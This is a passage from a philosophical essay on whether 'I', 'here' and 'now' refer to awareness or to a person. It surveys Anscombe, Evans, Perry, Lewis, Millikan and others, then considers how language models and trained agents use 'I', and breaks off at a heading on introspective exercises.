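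Botterell and Stainton (2018), in *An Anscombean Reference for 'I'?*, find this objection so obvious that they doubt Anscombe can have held the view. They build on Stainton (2018), in *Re-reading Anscombe on 'I'*, who argues that she rejected only a demanding notion of reference derived from the logician Gottlob Frege. On that notion, a referring word comes with a conception of its object, as "Chicago" comes with the conception of a city. Botterell and Stainton attribute to her a "deflated" alternative, on which what someone asserts with "I" is true if it is true of whoever asserts it. What kind of thing makes assertions then depends on facts about the world, not on the meaning of "I". They suggest that in our world it is a person, in the sense in which the law speaks of offences against the person.

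Wiseman (2017), in *What am I and What am I doing?*, accepts that Anscombe's "I" does not refer but thinks readers have overemphasized the argument about Cartesian egos. On Wiseman's reading, Anscombe was chiefly investigating how people know what they are doing without observing themselves. A woman crossing the road to post a letter can say so without first finding a person and then noticing what that person is doing. Anscombe held that people who speak this way express self-consciousness without referring to themselves.

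Anscombe does not support the reference claim on any of these readings, because she did not think that "I" refers to an inner subject. She may have thought that it refers to nothing, or that it refers to a person in some undemanding way. Her argument helps a defender of the claim only if its premises are true, and most of her critics reject the requirement that the referent be present to the speaker.

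### Garret's objections

Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, accepts that "I" cannot miss its object but explains this by the self-reference rule, on which any use of "I" refers to whoever produced it. Since every use of "I" has a producer, it always has something to refer to. The producer does not have to perceive anything, so the rule works in the tank as well as at the tram stop. On Garret's account, Descartes's certainty vividly illustrates this rule, because thinking a thought with "I" in it guarantees that its thinker exists.

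Anscombe also assumed that if "I" referred to a body, the speaker would have to be aware of it as a body. Garret, following Shoemaker, sees no reason to accept this. If people do perceive themselves by introspection, they may be perceiving something bodily without it seeming bodily, just as a swimmer in the dark can brush against a rope without recognizing it as a rope.

Garret traces both assumptions to a mistaken comparison between "I" and "this". On a plausible view he takes from Gareth Evans, a person can think of an object as "this" only if she is receiving information from it. To think of a place as "here", she needs only to be disposed to let information from that place guide her thinking if any arrives. If "I" resembles "here", then Anscombe in the tank can think of herself while receiving no information from herself. Garret notes that Anscombe never considered the comparison with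 "here".

Garret also doubts that an ego would be any more present to the speaker in the tank than a body. Hume reported that people who look for a self do not find one, and Garret thinks this is as true in the tank as anywhere else. By Anscombe's own standard, the proper conclusion would then be that nothing, material or immaterial, is present and that "I" does not refer. A defender of the view that "I" refers to awareness has to answer that awareness, unlike an ego, is present to itself in the tank. This is a claim about experience, which the rules for using "I" do not support.

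Garret gives two reasons to think that "I" refers. We can replace Ingrid's "I" with "Ingrid" in an ordinary statement without changing whether it is true. We can also infer "Someone is in pain" from "I am in pain", but we cannot infer "Something is raining" from "It is raining". He agrees with Anscombe that people often ascribe states to themselves without any idea of a subject being part of their experience. But it doesn't follow that there is no subject or, one could add, that the subject is hidden.

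### Whether the self-reference rule is enough

Palmira argues that the rule that "I" refers to the thinker of the thought cannot by itself explain why people can't coherently wonder whom their own "I" refers to. The difficulty comes from thought insertion. One patient with schizophrenia reported that the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. She seems to accept that she is having the thoughts but deny that she is producing them. "Thinker" could therefore mean the person who produces a thought or the person who has it, and the rule has to specify which.

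Palmira chooses the recipient, proposing that "I" refers to whoever, on attending to the thought, is introspectively aware of what it is like to have it. Unlike Kaplan's rule, this one uses conscious experience to explain how "I" gets its referent. Santiago Echeverri, whose version Palmira is criticising, replies that such a patient questions only whether she is the thought's author, never whether she is having it, so the bare rule needs no addition.

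If Palmira is right, a speaker could not refer with "I" without some capacity for awareness of her own thoughts, which helps a defender of the reference claim. But on Palmira's account the speaker is acquainted with how her thoughts feel, not with a self, and Palmira says this is compatible with Hume's failure to find a self. The rule also selects the one who is aware rather than the awareness, and it allows the one who is aware to be a human being.

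### Evans on the body

Evans raised a different objection to the argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He pointed out that many judgements about the body are immune to misidentification, though Wittgenstein's examples may suggest that only judgements about the mind are. If Ingrid feels that her legs are crossed, she cannot sensibly ask "Someone's legs are crossed, but are they mine?" The same applies when she feels someone push her, or feels hot and sticky. Evans called this "the most powerful antidote to a Cartesian conception of the self".

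His positive account has three parts, which Bermúdez (2026) summarises in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*. A person's "I"-thoughts respond directly to certain information about herself: introspection, the felt position and movement of her limbs, what she sees of her movement past other things, and her memories of her past. These thoughts also lead directly to action. Finally, she can locate herself in a world that is not centred on her, as Ingrid does when she works out where she is on a map of Oslo. Someone with all these abilities thinks of herself as an embodied thing located among other things.

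The tank temporarily blocks much of this information, but she remains ready to use it. If the anaesthetic wore off and Anscombe felt a cramp, she would at once think "I have a cramp", without first working out that the cramped body belonged to the person she had been calling "I". On Evans's view, then, her thoughts in the tank are already about an embodied thing. But he thought that a subject whom scientists kept permanently in a vat and fed with hallucinations could not form an adequate idea of himself, and so his "I" might not refer. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that awareness alone is enough for "I" to refer, since the subject in the vat has plenty of experiences.

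Newstead argues that a Cartesian can withstand this reasoning. When Ingrid feels a push and says "I am being pushed", the Cartesian can agree that she cannot have mistaken somebody else's body for hers, but insist that "I" here is short for "my body". Evans has shown that the judgement is immune to error about which person has the body, but he has assumed, rather than proved, that this person is also the self. The Cartesian also wants a firmer foundation than immunity. Ingrid could be hallucinating the push, in which case nobody is being pushed, and the Cartesian will base a conception of the self only on what survives that doubt.

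This defence makes "I" ambiguous. From "I am thinking about coffee" and "I am sitting down", Ingrid can conclude that the same thing is both thinking about coffee and sitting down. But if "I" refers to her mind in one premise and her body in the other, she can conclude only that her mind is thinking and her body is sitting. Newstead shows how a Cartesian can rewrite such arguments with extra steps about which mind owns which body, and thinks someone prepared to go far enough can always rescue the view. The rewritten arguments are clumsier, though, and their conclusions are weaker than the ones people ordinarily draw.

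*The polysemy of "I"* (2026) defends a different kind of ambiguity, in which a first-person thought may be anchored to the thinker, an agent, a perceiver, a body or something else. The paper argues that these anchors do not form a unity, so one cannot simply posit a minimal self behind them all. A defender who claims that "I" has several senses, so that it can refer to awareness, therefore also allows it to refer to several other things.

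Newstead concludes more generally that we cannot infer what kind of thing a judgement is about from its immunity. Evans needs further premises to get from immune judgements about crossed legs to a bodily self, as does anyone who argues from immune judgements about pain to a bodiless one.

### Noonan's doubts about the guarantee

Noonan thinks the tank argument is completely persuasive against the view that "I" works like "this". It fails against the view that "I" works like "here" and "now", because people can use "here" without any information from their surroundings.

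He suspects that Anscombe thought she had already ruled this grouping out. At the start of her paper, she objects to explaining "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. In her example, John Smith reads aloud from a will that names John Horatio Auberon Smith, not knowing that he is that man. Smith is speaking of himself, but he would not say "I am John Horatio Auberon Smith". Anscombe argues that the explanation misses what is special about "I" if "himself" has this ordinary sense, and is circular if it means "himself, thought of as 'I'".

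Noonan replies that we can drop the word "himself" and say that, for any person x, when x uses "I", x refers to x. No name, description or other pronoun has that rule, though the rules for "here" and "now" are closely similar. Garret answers the same objection by accepting that the account is circular. He says an account of "I" that mentions first-person thinking can still be informative if it goes on to describe how such thinking works.

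Unlike Garret, Noonan goes on to reject the guarantee itself. If "I" works like "here", it should be able to fail as "here" does. When a person asks "Where is here?" with no particular region in mind, she is in a great many overlapping places at once and has not singled out any of them. People do not normally overlap in this way, but Noonan describes cases in which they might:

- A person thinks by means of her brain, and it is not absurd to say that the brain thinks too. If so, there are two thinkers of her thought "I weigh sixteen stone". The thought is true if the whole animal weighs sixteen stone, so "I" refers to the animal, and the brain is thinking an "I"-thought that is not about itself.
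- Surgeons will transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies. On David Lewis's description, two people, Lefty and Righty, have shared one body all along. When they say "I am hungry" before the operation, neither has any way of referring to himself alone.
- Conjoined twins might share a cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, but have separate brainstems. If there are two thinkers here, neither may be able to single itself out.

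Philosophers can describe every one of these cases differently. Derek Parfit, for instance, held that when the brain is divided, the original person ceases to exist and two new people begin to exist. Noonan argues that nothing shows his own descriptions to be wrong, though he does not claim to refute the alternatives. He adds that choosing between them merely to protect the guarantee would be a "conventionalist sulk". His argument makes the guarantee doubtful but does not prove it false.

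A defender might point out that "I" would have a single referent in these cases if it referred to awareness, since person and brain, or Lefty and Righty, arguably share one stream of experience. But this reading does not fit what the thinkers go on to say. "I weigh sixteen stone" would be false if "I" referred to an awareness. And if Lefty and Righty know about the operation, each would like to be able to ask whether he will wake up on the left or on the right, which is not a question about something they share.

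### "Here" and "now" in the tank

Anscombe's tank seems to offer a direct argument for the unity claim. In *Indexical Duality*, Kapitan (2016) describes a kidnapped heiress, locked in the trunk of a car, who thinks "It is quiet here now" and has no other way of locating herself. Anscombe could think the same in her tank, where no place, clock or change in the light is present to her senses. If "I", "here" and "now" still refer, if their referents must be present to her, and if only awareness is present, then all three words refer to awareness.

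However, the argument works only if "I", "here" and "now" are each guaranteed to refer, and the guarantee is not equally strong for all three. Jurić's evil demon could deceive a thinker about whether there is any such place as "here", but not about its being now. On Noonan's account, "here" often has no definite referent, and "now" has the same problem. The step from "the word cannot fail to refer" to "its referent must be present" is therefore weakest for "here", because there is little certainty of reference to explain.

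Even if we grant the guarantee, a Cartesian ego is a bad candidate for "here", because Descartes's thinking thing takes up no space. It is also a bad candidate for "now", because a thinker is not a time. In the tank, "now" most naturally refers to the time at which Anscombe is thinking. Her thoughts succeed one another there, so she may well keep some awareness of time after losing awareness of place. The argument therefore points towards a thinker for "I" and a moment for "now", and leaves "here" with no obvious referent.

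Suppose that a fire alarm is ringing beside the tank, but she can't hear it, and she thinks "It is quiet here now". Most people would say that she is mistaken, because it is noisy there. If "here" referred to her awareness, she would be right, because no sound appears in it. The same applies if she thinks "It is still light now" after the sun has set, or "I am unhurt" when she has cut her leg without feeling it. In all three cases, whether she is right depends on facts outside her awareness, about a room, a time and a human being.

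The defender can reply that she might mean only that no sounds are appearing to her, in which case the alarm would not make her wrong. But that is a different thought, and being in the tank does not force her to think it. The heiress who thinks "It is quiet here now" probably wants to know where "here" is, and the police who open the trunk could tell her.

### Dr Lauben and the private "I"

Frege's essay *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought", 1918) seems to offer better support for a private referent. In his example, Dr Gustav Lauben says "I was wounded". Leo Peter hears him and later says "Dr Gustav Lauben was wounded". Frege asks whether the two men have expressed the same thought. Suppose Rudolph Lingens heard both remarks but did not know that the first speaker was Dr Lauben. Lingens could understand both without realising that they concern the same man, so he understands something different by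 each.

Frege adds that each person is presented to himself in "a special and primitive way" unavailable to anyone else. When Lauben thinks that he was wounded, he probably relies on this way of being presented, and only he can grasp the resulting thought. He therefore cannot communicate it, so he must use "I" in another sense when he talks to people, perhaps that of "he who is speaking to you at this moment".

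For Frege, a sense is a way in which an object is given, not the object itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses but both refer to Venus. Even if Lauben has a private way of thinking about himself, he can still be thinking about the same doctor whom Leo Peter mentions by name. Bermúdez doubts that Frege had a settled doctrine of private senses. Frege wrote that Lauben's thought is *probably* based on the primitive way in which he is presented to himself, but never called this way of being presented a sense. He also left his question about Lauben and Leo Peter unanswered.

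Kapitan takes the private sense more seriously and extends it to other indexicals. Lauben has to think of himself before he speaks, and he doesn't do so by noticing an utterance and working out who is making it. Kapitan calls the sense involved in this thinking "executive" and the sense a hearer uses "interpretive". The heiress's "here" and "now" are also executive, since she picks out a place and a time without interpreting anyone's words. On this theory all three words have an executive sense, but they still present different things to her.

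A recent exchange concerns whether "I"-thoughts are private. Bermúdez holds that in the right context "I" and "you" can express the same thought. If Ingrid says "I am a philosopher" and a stranger answers "You are not", he is denying exactly what she said. If he believes her, he seems to learn the same thing she told him. Bermúdez explains that they can share the thought because both are able to locate Ingrid in the world.

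Valente (2026), in *Asymmetries between 'you' and 'I'*, replies that people can learn from each other without sharing a thought. Suppose Valente tells Johannes "I am human" on Monday and again on Tuesday, when Johannes does not recognise him. Valente has expressed the same thought twice, but Johannes has grasped two different thoughts, since he could rationally believe one and doubt the other. He may still have gained knowledge on both days.

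Valente's main argument concerns action and uses a case from Perry. A bear is about to attack Ann while Bill watches. Ann thinks "I am about to be attacked" and curls up, and Bill thinks "You are about to be attacked" and runs for help. Valente supposes that they are ideally rational and have told each other everything they believe and want. If "I" and "you" expressed the same thoughts, they would now have all the same beliefs and desires. Valente holds that ideally rational people with the same beliefs and desires have the same reasons for acting, but Ann and Bill have different reasons. So the thought Ann expresses with "I" cannot be the one Bill expresses with "you".

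Bermúdez rejects the principle that reasons depend only on beliefs and desires. Ann and Bill also see different things, and perception connects a general belief about bears to the situation in front of them. On his account, the private element is Ann's perception of the bear coming at her. This gives private experience a part in explaining why she curls up, but it doesn't support the reference claim, because her perception is one of the contents of her experience and isn't what her "I" refers to.

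Verdejo (2026), in *Thoughts about oneself to share in context*, agrees with Bermúdez that "I"-thoughts can be shared. Verdejo infers that if the stranger who says "You are a philosopher" can think the same thought that Ingrid expresses with "I", then he is thinking an "I"-thought about somebody else. On this view, an "I"-thought refers to its subject, who need not be the person thinking it. This would directly undermine the tank argument, because the stranger has only seen and heard Ingrid and has no inner access to her.

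Even if Valente is right that "I"-thoughts are private, that does not settle whether their referent is private or public. Other people can refer to things that only one person feels, as a dentist does when asking about a patient's toothache. So Bill's "you" could in principle refer to Ann's awareness, even if her thought is private. But Ann and Bill agree that a bear is about to attack her, and this counts against that reading. A bear can attack Ann, and a bullet can wound Dr Lauben, because they have bodies.

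## Whether using "I", "here" or "now" requires consciousness

Referring to a thing does not make it conscious. When Ingrid Solberg comes home and says "It is warm in here", the word "here" refers to her kitchen, which is not conscious.

Defenders of the reference claim can accept this, because they claim that "I", "here" and "now" pick out an awareness that exists anyway, not that the words create one. But in the kitchen example, which room "here" refers to depends on Ingrid, and the word still refers to a room rather than to something in her consciousness. So the fact that the referent of "here" depends on who is speaking doesn't show that the referent is subjective.

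It would be more damaging if something with no consciousness at all could use the words correctly. Such a case is hard to establish, because a defender can always say that the candidate isn't really using the words, or that it is conscious.

### A map

The words "You are here" beside a red dot on a park map can be right or wrong, although the map is only painted metal. "You" ordinarily refers to whoever is reading, and "here" to the place where the map stands. If a workman bolts the map to the wrong gate, the dot will mislead visitors.

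But the map's designers used the words in advance, much as Ingrid used "now" in her answering-machine message, and it is doubtful that the map itself uses them. The example shows that a token can refer without any awareness accompanying it where and when it refers, but not that such tokens could exist if nobody had ever been conscious.

The "you are here" map also depends on its reader. Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, points out that a token of "here" doesn't indicate where it is. The listener has to know that already, which is why a "here" shouted in the dark is useless to someone who is deaf in one ear and can't tell where sounds come from. A visitor at the gate can see where the map is, and the dot marks that spot on it. But to use the map, she has to take herself to be the "you", which the map can't do for her.

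### The "A"-users

Anscombe invented a community of speakers who seem to lack this ability. As Garret describes them, each has a different letter from "B" to "Z" stamped on the chest and back, where other people can see it. Each also has "A" stamped on the wrist, and uses "A" only to speak of himself. To report his own actions, a man looks at what the body with that wrist is doing and says, for example, "A is crossing the road". If other people say "B is limping", and he knows that A is B, he concludes "A is limping".

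Anscombe denies that "A" is a translation of "I", because her description of the people who use "A" does not give them self-consciousness. She compares them to Baldy, a character in William James who falls out of a wagonette and, when told that Baldy fell out, says, "Poor Baldy!"

Garret lists several differences between "A" and "I". An "A"-user might mistake somebody else's wrist for his own, or hallucinate a wrist with "A" on it, so "A" can refer to the wrong person or to nobody. Neither mistake is possible with "I", because of the self-reference rule. Every judgement with "A" also rests on observation or inference, whereas many judgements with "I" need no evidence. Even if an "A"-user can feel pain, he has to learn that A is in pain by noticing how A behaves.

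The "A"-users are therefore not an example of people who use "I" without self-consciousness, since they do not have the word "I". They even seem to support the view that using "I" requires self-consciousness. Each of them uses "A" only for himself, but "A" is still not equivalent to "I" because its users lack self-consciousness.

However, self-consciousness in this sense differs from phenomenal consciousness. Garret notes that Anscombe's description of the "A"-users fits both conscious beings who feel pleasure and pain and beings that aren't conscious at all. Either way, they can't know about themselves without looking. For Garret, self-consciousness just is having thoughts about oneself with the special features of "I", and he sees no objection here to the idea that a purely physical system could have such thoughts.

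Ball, in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, describes a community that is almost the reverse. Its language has no indexicals, but by convention each person has a name beginning with "C" that they use only where an English speaker would use "I". An amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens, who has forgotten his name, might choose "Christopher". When he works out who he is, he says, "Christopher is Rudolf Lingens!" His discovery is as self-conscious as anyone's. A proper name can therefore express self-consciousness when the speaker has the right kind of thought, and "A" doesn't express it because its users lack that kind of thought.

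### A duplicate without experience

A cleaner test is a being physically identical to Ingrid but with no experience, which philosophers call a zombie. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, define zombies slightly more loosely, as functionally identical to human beings. They summarise the argument that if zombies are conceivable, function alone cannot fully explain consciousness.

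Suppose Ingrid's duplicate returns to the tram stop and says "I left my gloves here", and a stranger who hears this looks under the bench and finds them. If the duplicate counts as an agent, then under Kaplan's rules "I" refers to the duplicate and "here" to the tram stop, and the sentence is true. Someone who thinks that only a conscious being can use "I" has to treat the sentence as meaningless, even though the stranger understood it and acted on it.

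Suppose the zombie duplicate says "I am conscious". Most people would call this false. But it can be false only if "I" refers to the duplicate, which lacks consciousness. If "I" could refer only to awareness, the duplicate's "I" would refer to nothing, and the duplicate would not be making a mistake about itself.

The case does not refute the reference claim. Many philosophers think such a duplicate is impossible, because anything physically identical to Ingrid would feel cold whenever she did. If they are right, we can't learn from the case who can use "I". Even if the duplicate is possible, we conclude that its "I" refers by applying a rule that a defender of the claim may not accept for basic uses.

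Still, the duplicate limits the defender's arguments. It learns "I", "here" and "now", uses them and corrects other people's mistakes with them exactly as Ingrid does, so no fact about her outward use of the words could show that her words refer to awareness. The defender has to rely on something only Ingrid can notice, or on an argument about thought.

Wu and Xiao also cite the philosopher Todd Moody, who held that a society of zombies would never come up with the idea of conscious experience, since none of its members would have any. Even if Moody was right about words such as "experience", zombies would still need words for the speaker, the place and the time for everyday tasks such as catching a tram. His argument is therefore a reason to separate "I", "here" and "now" from the vocabulary of consciousness.

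### The essential indexical

The best reply to all these cases is about the thoughts people use the words to express, rather than the words themselves. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail was thicker each time Perry went around the counter. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

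Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He changed his behaviour when he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess". If "I" is replaced with "John Perry", the belief no longer explains the change. Believing that John Perry is making a mess would lead him to check his own cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which also contains "I".

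A description can't replace "I" either. Perry might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. Also, if he had forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, his belief about the bearded philosopher in Safeway would be false, but his belief "I am making a mess" would be true.

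Perry gives similar examples for time and place. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office until he realises that it starts now. The writer of a hiking guide knows the best way out of the wilderness from Gilmore Lake, but he is lost and doesn't move until he comes to believe "this is the Mt. Tallac trail and that is Gilmore Lake".

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, turned such cases into a theory of belief. He takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds where it is true, and a property to be the set of possible beings that have it. On this view, anyone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. Every proposition corresponds to a property of this kind, which either everyone in a given world has or nobody does. But some inhabitants of a world have the property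 of being on the sixth floor of the Stanford library and others lack it, so no proposition corresponds to it. Nobody can therefore learn that he is on the sixth floor just by learning which world he lives in.

Lewis illustrates this with two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and therefore know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thinks it is possible that neither knows which of the two he is. They would then lack a kind of knowledge that isn't knowledge of a proposition, which Lewis calls knowledge *de se*, or of oneself.

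These examples show what the map at the park gate lacks. Lewis, discussing Perry's case of Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library, regrets that the library has no little maps with a dot marked "location of this map". Such a map would help Lingens only if he could think "that is where I am". A defender of the reference claim can say that this thought is the basic use of "I" and "here", and that only a conscious subject can have it.

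Perry and Lewis give good reasons to think that some first-person thoughts cannot be replaced by descriptions, but their examples do not show that awareness distinguishes these thoughts from descriptive ones. Perry was conscious the whole time he was pushing his cart, and his belief changed when he looked at his own sack. If awareness is constant, as the constancy claim says, it was the same before and after that change.

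The gods are an even clearer example. Nothing in Lewis's story implies that they lack experience, and he suggests that they may not know where they are because they see every part of their world equally perfectly. A god could be vividly aware of both mountains and still not know which one he lived on, and more awareness would not help him.

Jurić goes further and concludes that gods with only non-indexical knowledge would not know that they themselves existed. This conflicts with Lewis's theory, in which believing a proposition means ascribing to oneself the property of living in a certain kind of world. On that theory, each god already ascribes properties to himself, so he could know that he exists without knowing which mountain he is on.

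Perry's examples also count slightly against the unity claim. The professor knows who and where he is but not that it is noon, while the hiker knows who he is but not where he is. If "I", "here" and "now" all expressed acquaintance with one awareness, it would be surprising that people can lose track of the time or the place separately. On Jurić's view, neither man has lost the pure "here" or "now", only the knowledge of which place or time it is. But the professor gets up because he gains that knowledge.

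### Whether the essential thoughts are indexical

Millikan accepts that people need a special way of thinking about themselves in order to act, but denies that it is indexical. She argues that knowing how an indexical relates to its referent, for example that "I" refers to whoever produced it, often does not help people act. Suppose you receive an undated postcard from Barcelona, signed by Alvin, that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". You know that Alvin produced the "I" and that you are holding it, but you still don't know where he is now or how to reach him.

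According to Millikan, a person needs a mental name for herself that is connected to her abilities. She calls her own "@RM". Like her other names, it refers to Ruth Millikan, but no other name is connected in the same way to what she can do. For example, if a guard tells her that the trigger for her cell door is under her left index finger, she can escape without perceiving anything, as long as she knows how to press that finger down.

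On this account, "@RM" refers to the woman whose finger it is. Its function makes it special, and Millikan explains that function without mentioning what it is like to have the thought. Her explanation would allow a robot to have an inner label connected to its own motors in the same way. One might doubt that such a robot would really be thinking, but that doubt would need a basis other than the essential indexical.

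Ball reaches a similar conclusion from the assumption that thinking is a kind of computation. Reasoning requires detecting when two mental representations have the same content. Suppose that a mental "that" belonged to a single computational type, whatever it referred to. Someone who thought "that is a cat" of one animal and "that is a dog" of another would be disposed to conclude that something is both a cat and a dog. People don't reason like this. But if the two representations belong to different computational types, Ball sees no good reason to group them together as one indexical. The example is weaker evidence about "I", because all of one thinker's "I"-thoughts are about the same thinker, so the bad inference does not arise.

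Perry says that critics such as Millikan misunderstood him. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, he explains that he did not mean to posit an inner word. In his new example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. She then looks at her watch, says "The Promotion Committee meeting starts now", and runs off. "Noon" and "now" refer to the same time, but the indexical "now" is essential for Fred to infer why she left.

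Jane's state of mind does not need to contain a "now". Perry holds that when any animal perceives, it gets information about what is happening in and around it at that place and time, without using an inner "I", "here" or "now". When he sees a waiter put a mug of beer in front of him, he learns something about the mug and about himself, and he reaches for the mug. So Perry, who supplied the defender's examples, does not think they reveal an inner "I", let alone what it refers to.

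In *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, Prosser (2015) agrees with Millikan that indexicality is not what matters, but argues that many common actions require a particular kind of mental state. Suppose someone thinks of a distant place, "it rains constantly there". When she arrives, she thinks "it rains constantly here" and opens her umbrella. She has kept her belief about the rain and added a belief about her own relation to the place.

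Prosser finds a comparable relation for "I". If Smith and Jones both want to raise Smith's arm, Smith can just raise it, while Jones has to reach over and lift it. Smith also receives information through Smith's senses. Prosser groups such facts into a single relation that each person has only to himself or herself. Lewis's gods know all such facts, including those about themselves, but lack the special access that subjects normally have to their own relations.

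Like Millikan, Prosser describes what is essential in terms of what a subject can do and what information the subject receives. He also uses an undemanding notion of belief, on which something has a belief if supposing that it does helps us explain its behaviour. Jurić objects that this leaves something out, because Smith thinks "I stand in this relation to the arm", not "Smith stands in this relation to it", so the "I" reappears in the account. Jurić can fairly ask for an explanation of Smith's special access, but the objection does not show that the explanation has to mention experience.

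Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than any of these writers, arguing in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that nobody has given a good reason to think that essential indexicals play any philosophically important role. The part of the book most relevant to consciousness concerns perception. They point out that if beliefs are essentially indexical, perceptions should be too. Otherwise it is hard to see how perceptions could justify beliefs.

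In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, John and Berit are in different places and both hear the same kind of sound coming from their left. Herman is facing Berit and hears her sound coming from his right. Cappelen and Dever say that the content of Berit's experience is that the sound is on Berit's left, and that John's is about John. The two experiences are alike only in that each person hears a sound as coming from his or her own left, although they seem to share the content "a sound on my left", which needs an indexical.

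Sebastián, writing in the same journal issue as Perry, replies that this does not adequately account for conscious experience. If John's and Berit's experiences can feel exactly alike, and experiences that feel alike share a content, then that content can't refer to either John or Berit, so it has to be perspectival. Many theories of perception accept both assumptions, though Cappelen and Dever can reject the second.

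Sebastián's argument connects consciousness to indexicality more directly than the examples of the shopper and the gods do. But even if every conscious perception has a content with an indexical element, it does not follow that everything with an indexical element is conscious, which is what the defender needs to show. Nor does it follow that the "my" in "a sound on my left" refers to awareness, since a sound can be on the left of a person but not of an awareness.

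### What a speaker needs and what a word refers to

Several philosophers think that people cannot understand "I", "here" or "now" unless they are already aware of themselves. Jurić quotes Manfred Frank, who wrote that "this", "here" and "now" can be learned or understood only by someone with "general, acquired awareness about him– or herself". Jurić holds that correct use of "I" presupposes self-consciousness. A trespasser who answers a night guard's "Who goes there?" with "I!" knows whom he means, but the guard hears only a voice, which could have come from a recording placed there in advance.

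In a passage that Jurić uses as an epigraph, Castañeda also defines a self as what the first-person pronoun denotes "in its proper and correct use". He infers that the way self-reference works reveals at least part of the structure of the self.

If Frank and Jurić are right that nobody can use "I" correctly without self-awareness, then maps, recordings and zombies do not really use it, and the strongest objection in this area fails. But their claim is about what a speaker needs to use the word, while the reference claim is about what the word refers to. A person needs eyesight to report the colour of a tram by looking at it, but her report is about the tram. Likewise, Ingrid may need to be aware of herself to say "I", but the word may still refer to Ingrid rather than to her awareness.

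Castañeda defines the self as whatever "I" denotes. If "I" denotes a human being, then by this definition the self is a human being. To conclude that the self is awareness, one has to show first that "I" denotes awareness.

The requirement is weaker still for "here" and "now". When Ingrid says "It is warm in here", her awareness of herself may help explain how she singles out the kitchen, but she seems to be describing the kitchen rather than her awareness.

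Frank and Jurić also disagree about which kind of awareness the speaker needs. Frank calls it acquired. If children acquire it while growing up, it cannot be the awareness that, according to the constancy claim, is present in every experience, including any that newborn babies have. Jurić denies that people can learn first-person consciousness from others. On that view it could be present from the beginning, but it would not explain why children need time to learn to use "I". They must also be acquiring some further ability, which might be closer to what Millikan and Prosser describe.

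### Machines that say "I"

Large language models produce "I" fluently, but Jurić would treat their "I" as a sound without meaning. Whether that is right depends partly on what the models can do with the word. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested four models with 1,600 multiple-choice questions, 400 each on "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". The questions rely on the way quotation changes what these words refer to. If a teacher reports "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the teacher, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'" it refers to Peter. Some background stories favoured the wrong answer, for example by describing Peter as arrogant, so that a reader would expect him to praise himself.

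The models averaged 99 per cent accuracy with "I" outside quotation marks. Inside quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed above 94 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3 fell to 17 per cent when the story favoured the wrong answer. With "here" outside quotation marks, all four models almost always chose the answer the story favoured, regardless of the grammar. With "tomorrow", they nearly always chose the day after the report, even inside quotation marks.

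These models were old by late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The results suggest that a system can handle "I" well and "here" badly, which would be surprising if both depended on a single ability. But the questions were about other speakers' words, not the models' own use of "I". Even a perfect score would show only that a model could apply the rules, and Kaplan states those rules without mentioning awareness.

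Language models learn "I" from people, so their use of it is weak evidence that they have anything like a self. Wu and Xiao tried to avoid this problem by training pairs of simple agents that had no language to begin with. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, and it could observe that state only at the first of ten steps. To earn rewards, both agents had to act on their own state and their partner's, so they had to tell each other their states. At each step, an agent could send one of six signals or stay silent.

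Wu and Xiao count a signal as indexical if it meets three conditions. It must carry much more information about the sender's state than about the partner's:

MI(signal; sender's state) ≫ MI(signal; partner's state)

Here MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The signal must also mean the same thing in different contexts, and the pair must do much worse without it. Signals of this kind emerged. In some training runs, Wu and Xiao also gave each agent an echo of its last signal, and sometimes corrupted the echo. These agents learned to detect mismatches between the signal they had selected and the echo they received, but agents trained without the echo did not.

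The experiment shows that signals about the sender can develop without any human example of "I". Wu and Xiao deliberately leave open whether any experience is involved. The agents may also not have had anything equivalent to "I". Each agent could tell who had sent a signal from the channel on which it arrived, so the signal only had to convey something like "state two", not "I am in state two". Similarly, Ingrid can learn the temperature outside her window from a thermometer that has no word for "here".

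Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, accepts that a model's "I" may refer to a model, a service, a fictional character or a role in the conversation, but this does not imply that the referent experiences anything. Khadangi calls such an "I" borrowed, because its associations with inner life come from human speakers. An "I" is anchored only if it refers to a continuing physical process that bears the consequences of its own choices. Those choices must change what the same process can later do, and a copy must not be able to take its place.

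Khadangi imagines two identical systems, Mirror and Heir, that both produce a sentence expressing worry that a decision will permanently change what "I" can become. Engineers regularly shut down Mirror's process and load its saved data into a new one. Heir's process continues, and its decisions irreversibly alter how it will work later. On Khadangi's theory, Heir's "I" is anchored and Mirror's is borrowed, even though the words are the same. Khadangi also tested four real models by stopping a running process and loading its saved data into a new one. The new process reproduced the original computation exactly in all twelve trials, so on this theory one cannot tell from the output or the computation whether an "I" is anchored.

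Khadangi conjectures that a process that bears consequences is conscious, even if it is a bacterium that meets the conditions. The experiment does not test this, and Khadangi acknowledges that it could be false. There might be a "liability zombie" that bears the consequences of everything it does but feels nothing. Its "I" would be anchored to a process with no awareness.

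## Introspective arguments for a constant background awareness

A defender of the reference claim can still appeal to something that only Ingrid Solberg can notice. Deikman describes two exercises that readers can use to look for it in less than a minute.

### Deikman's two exercises

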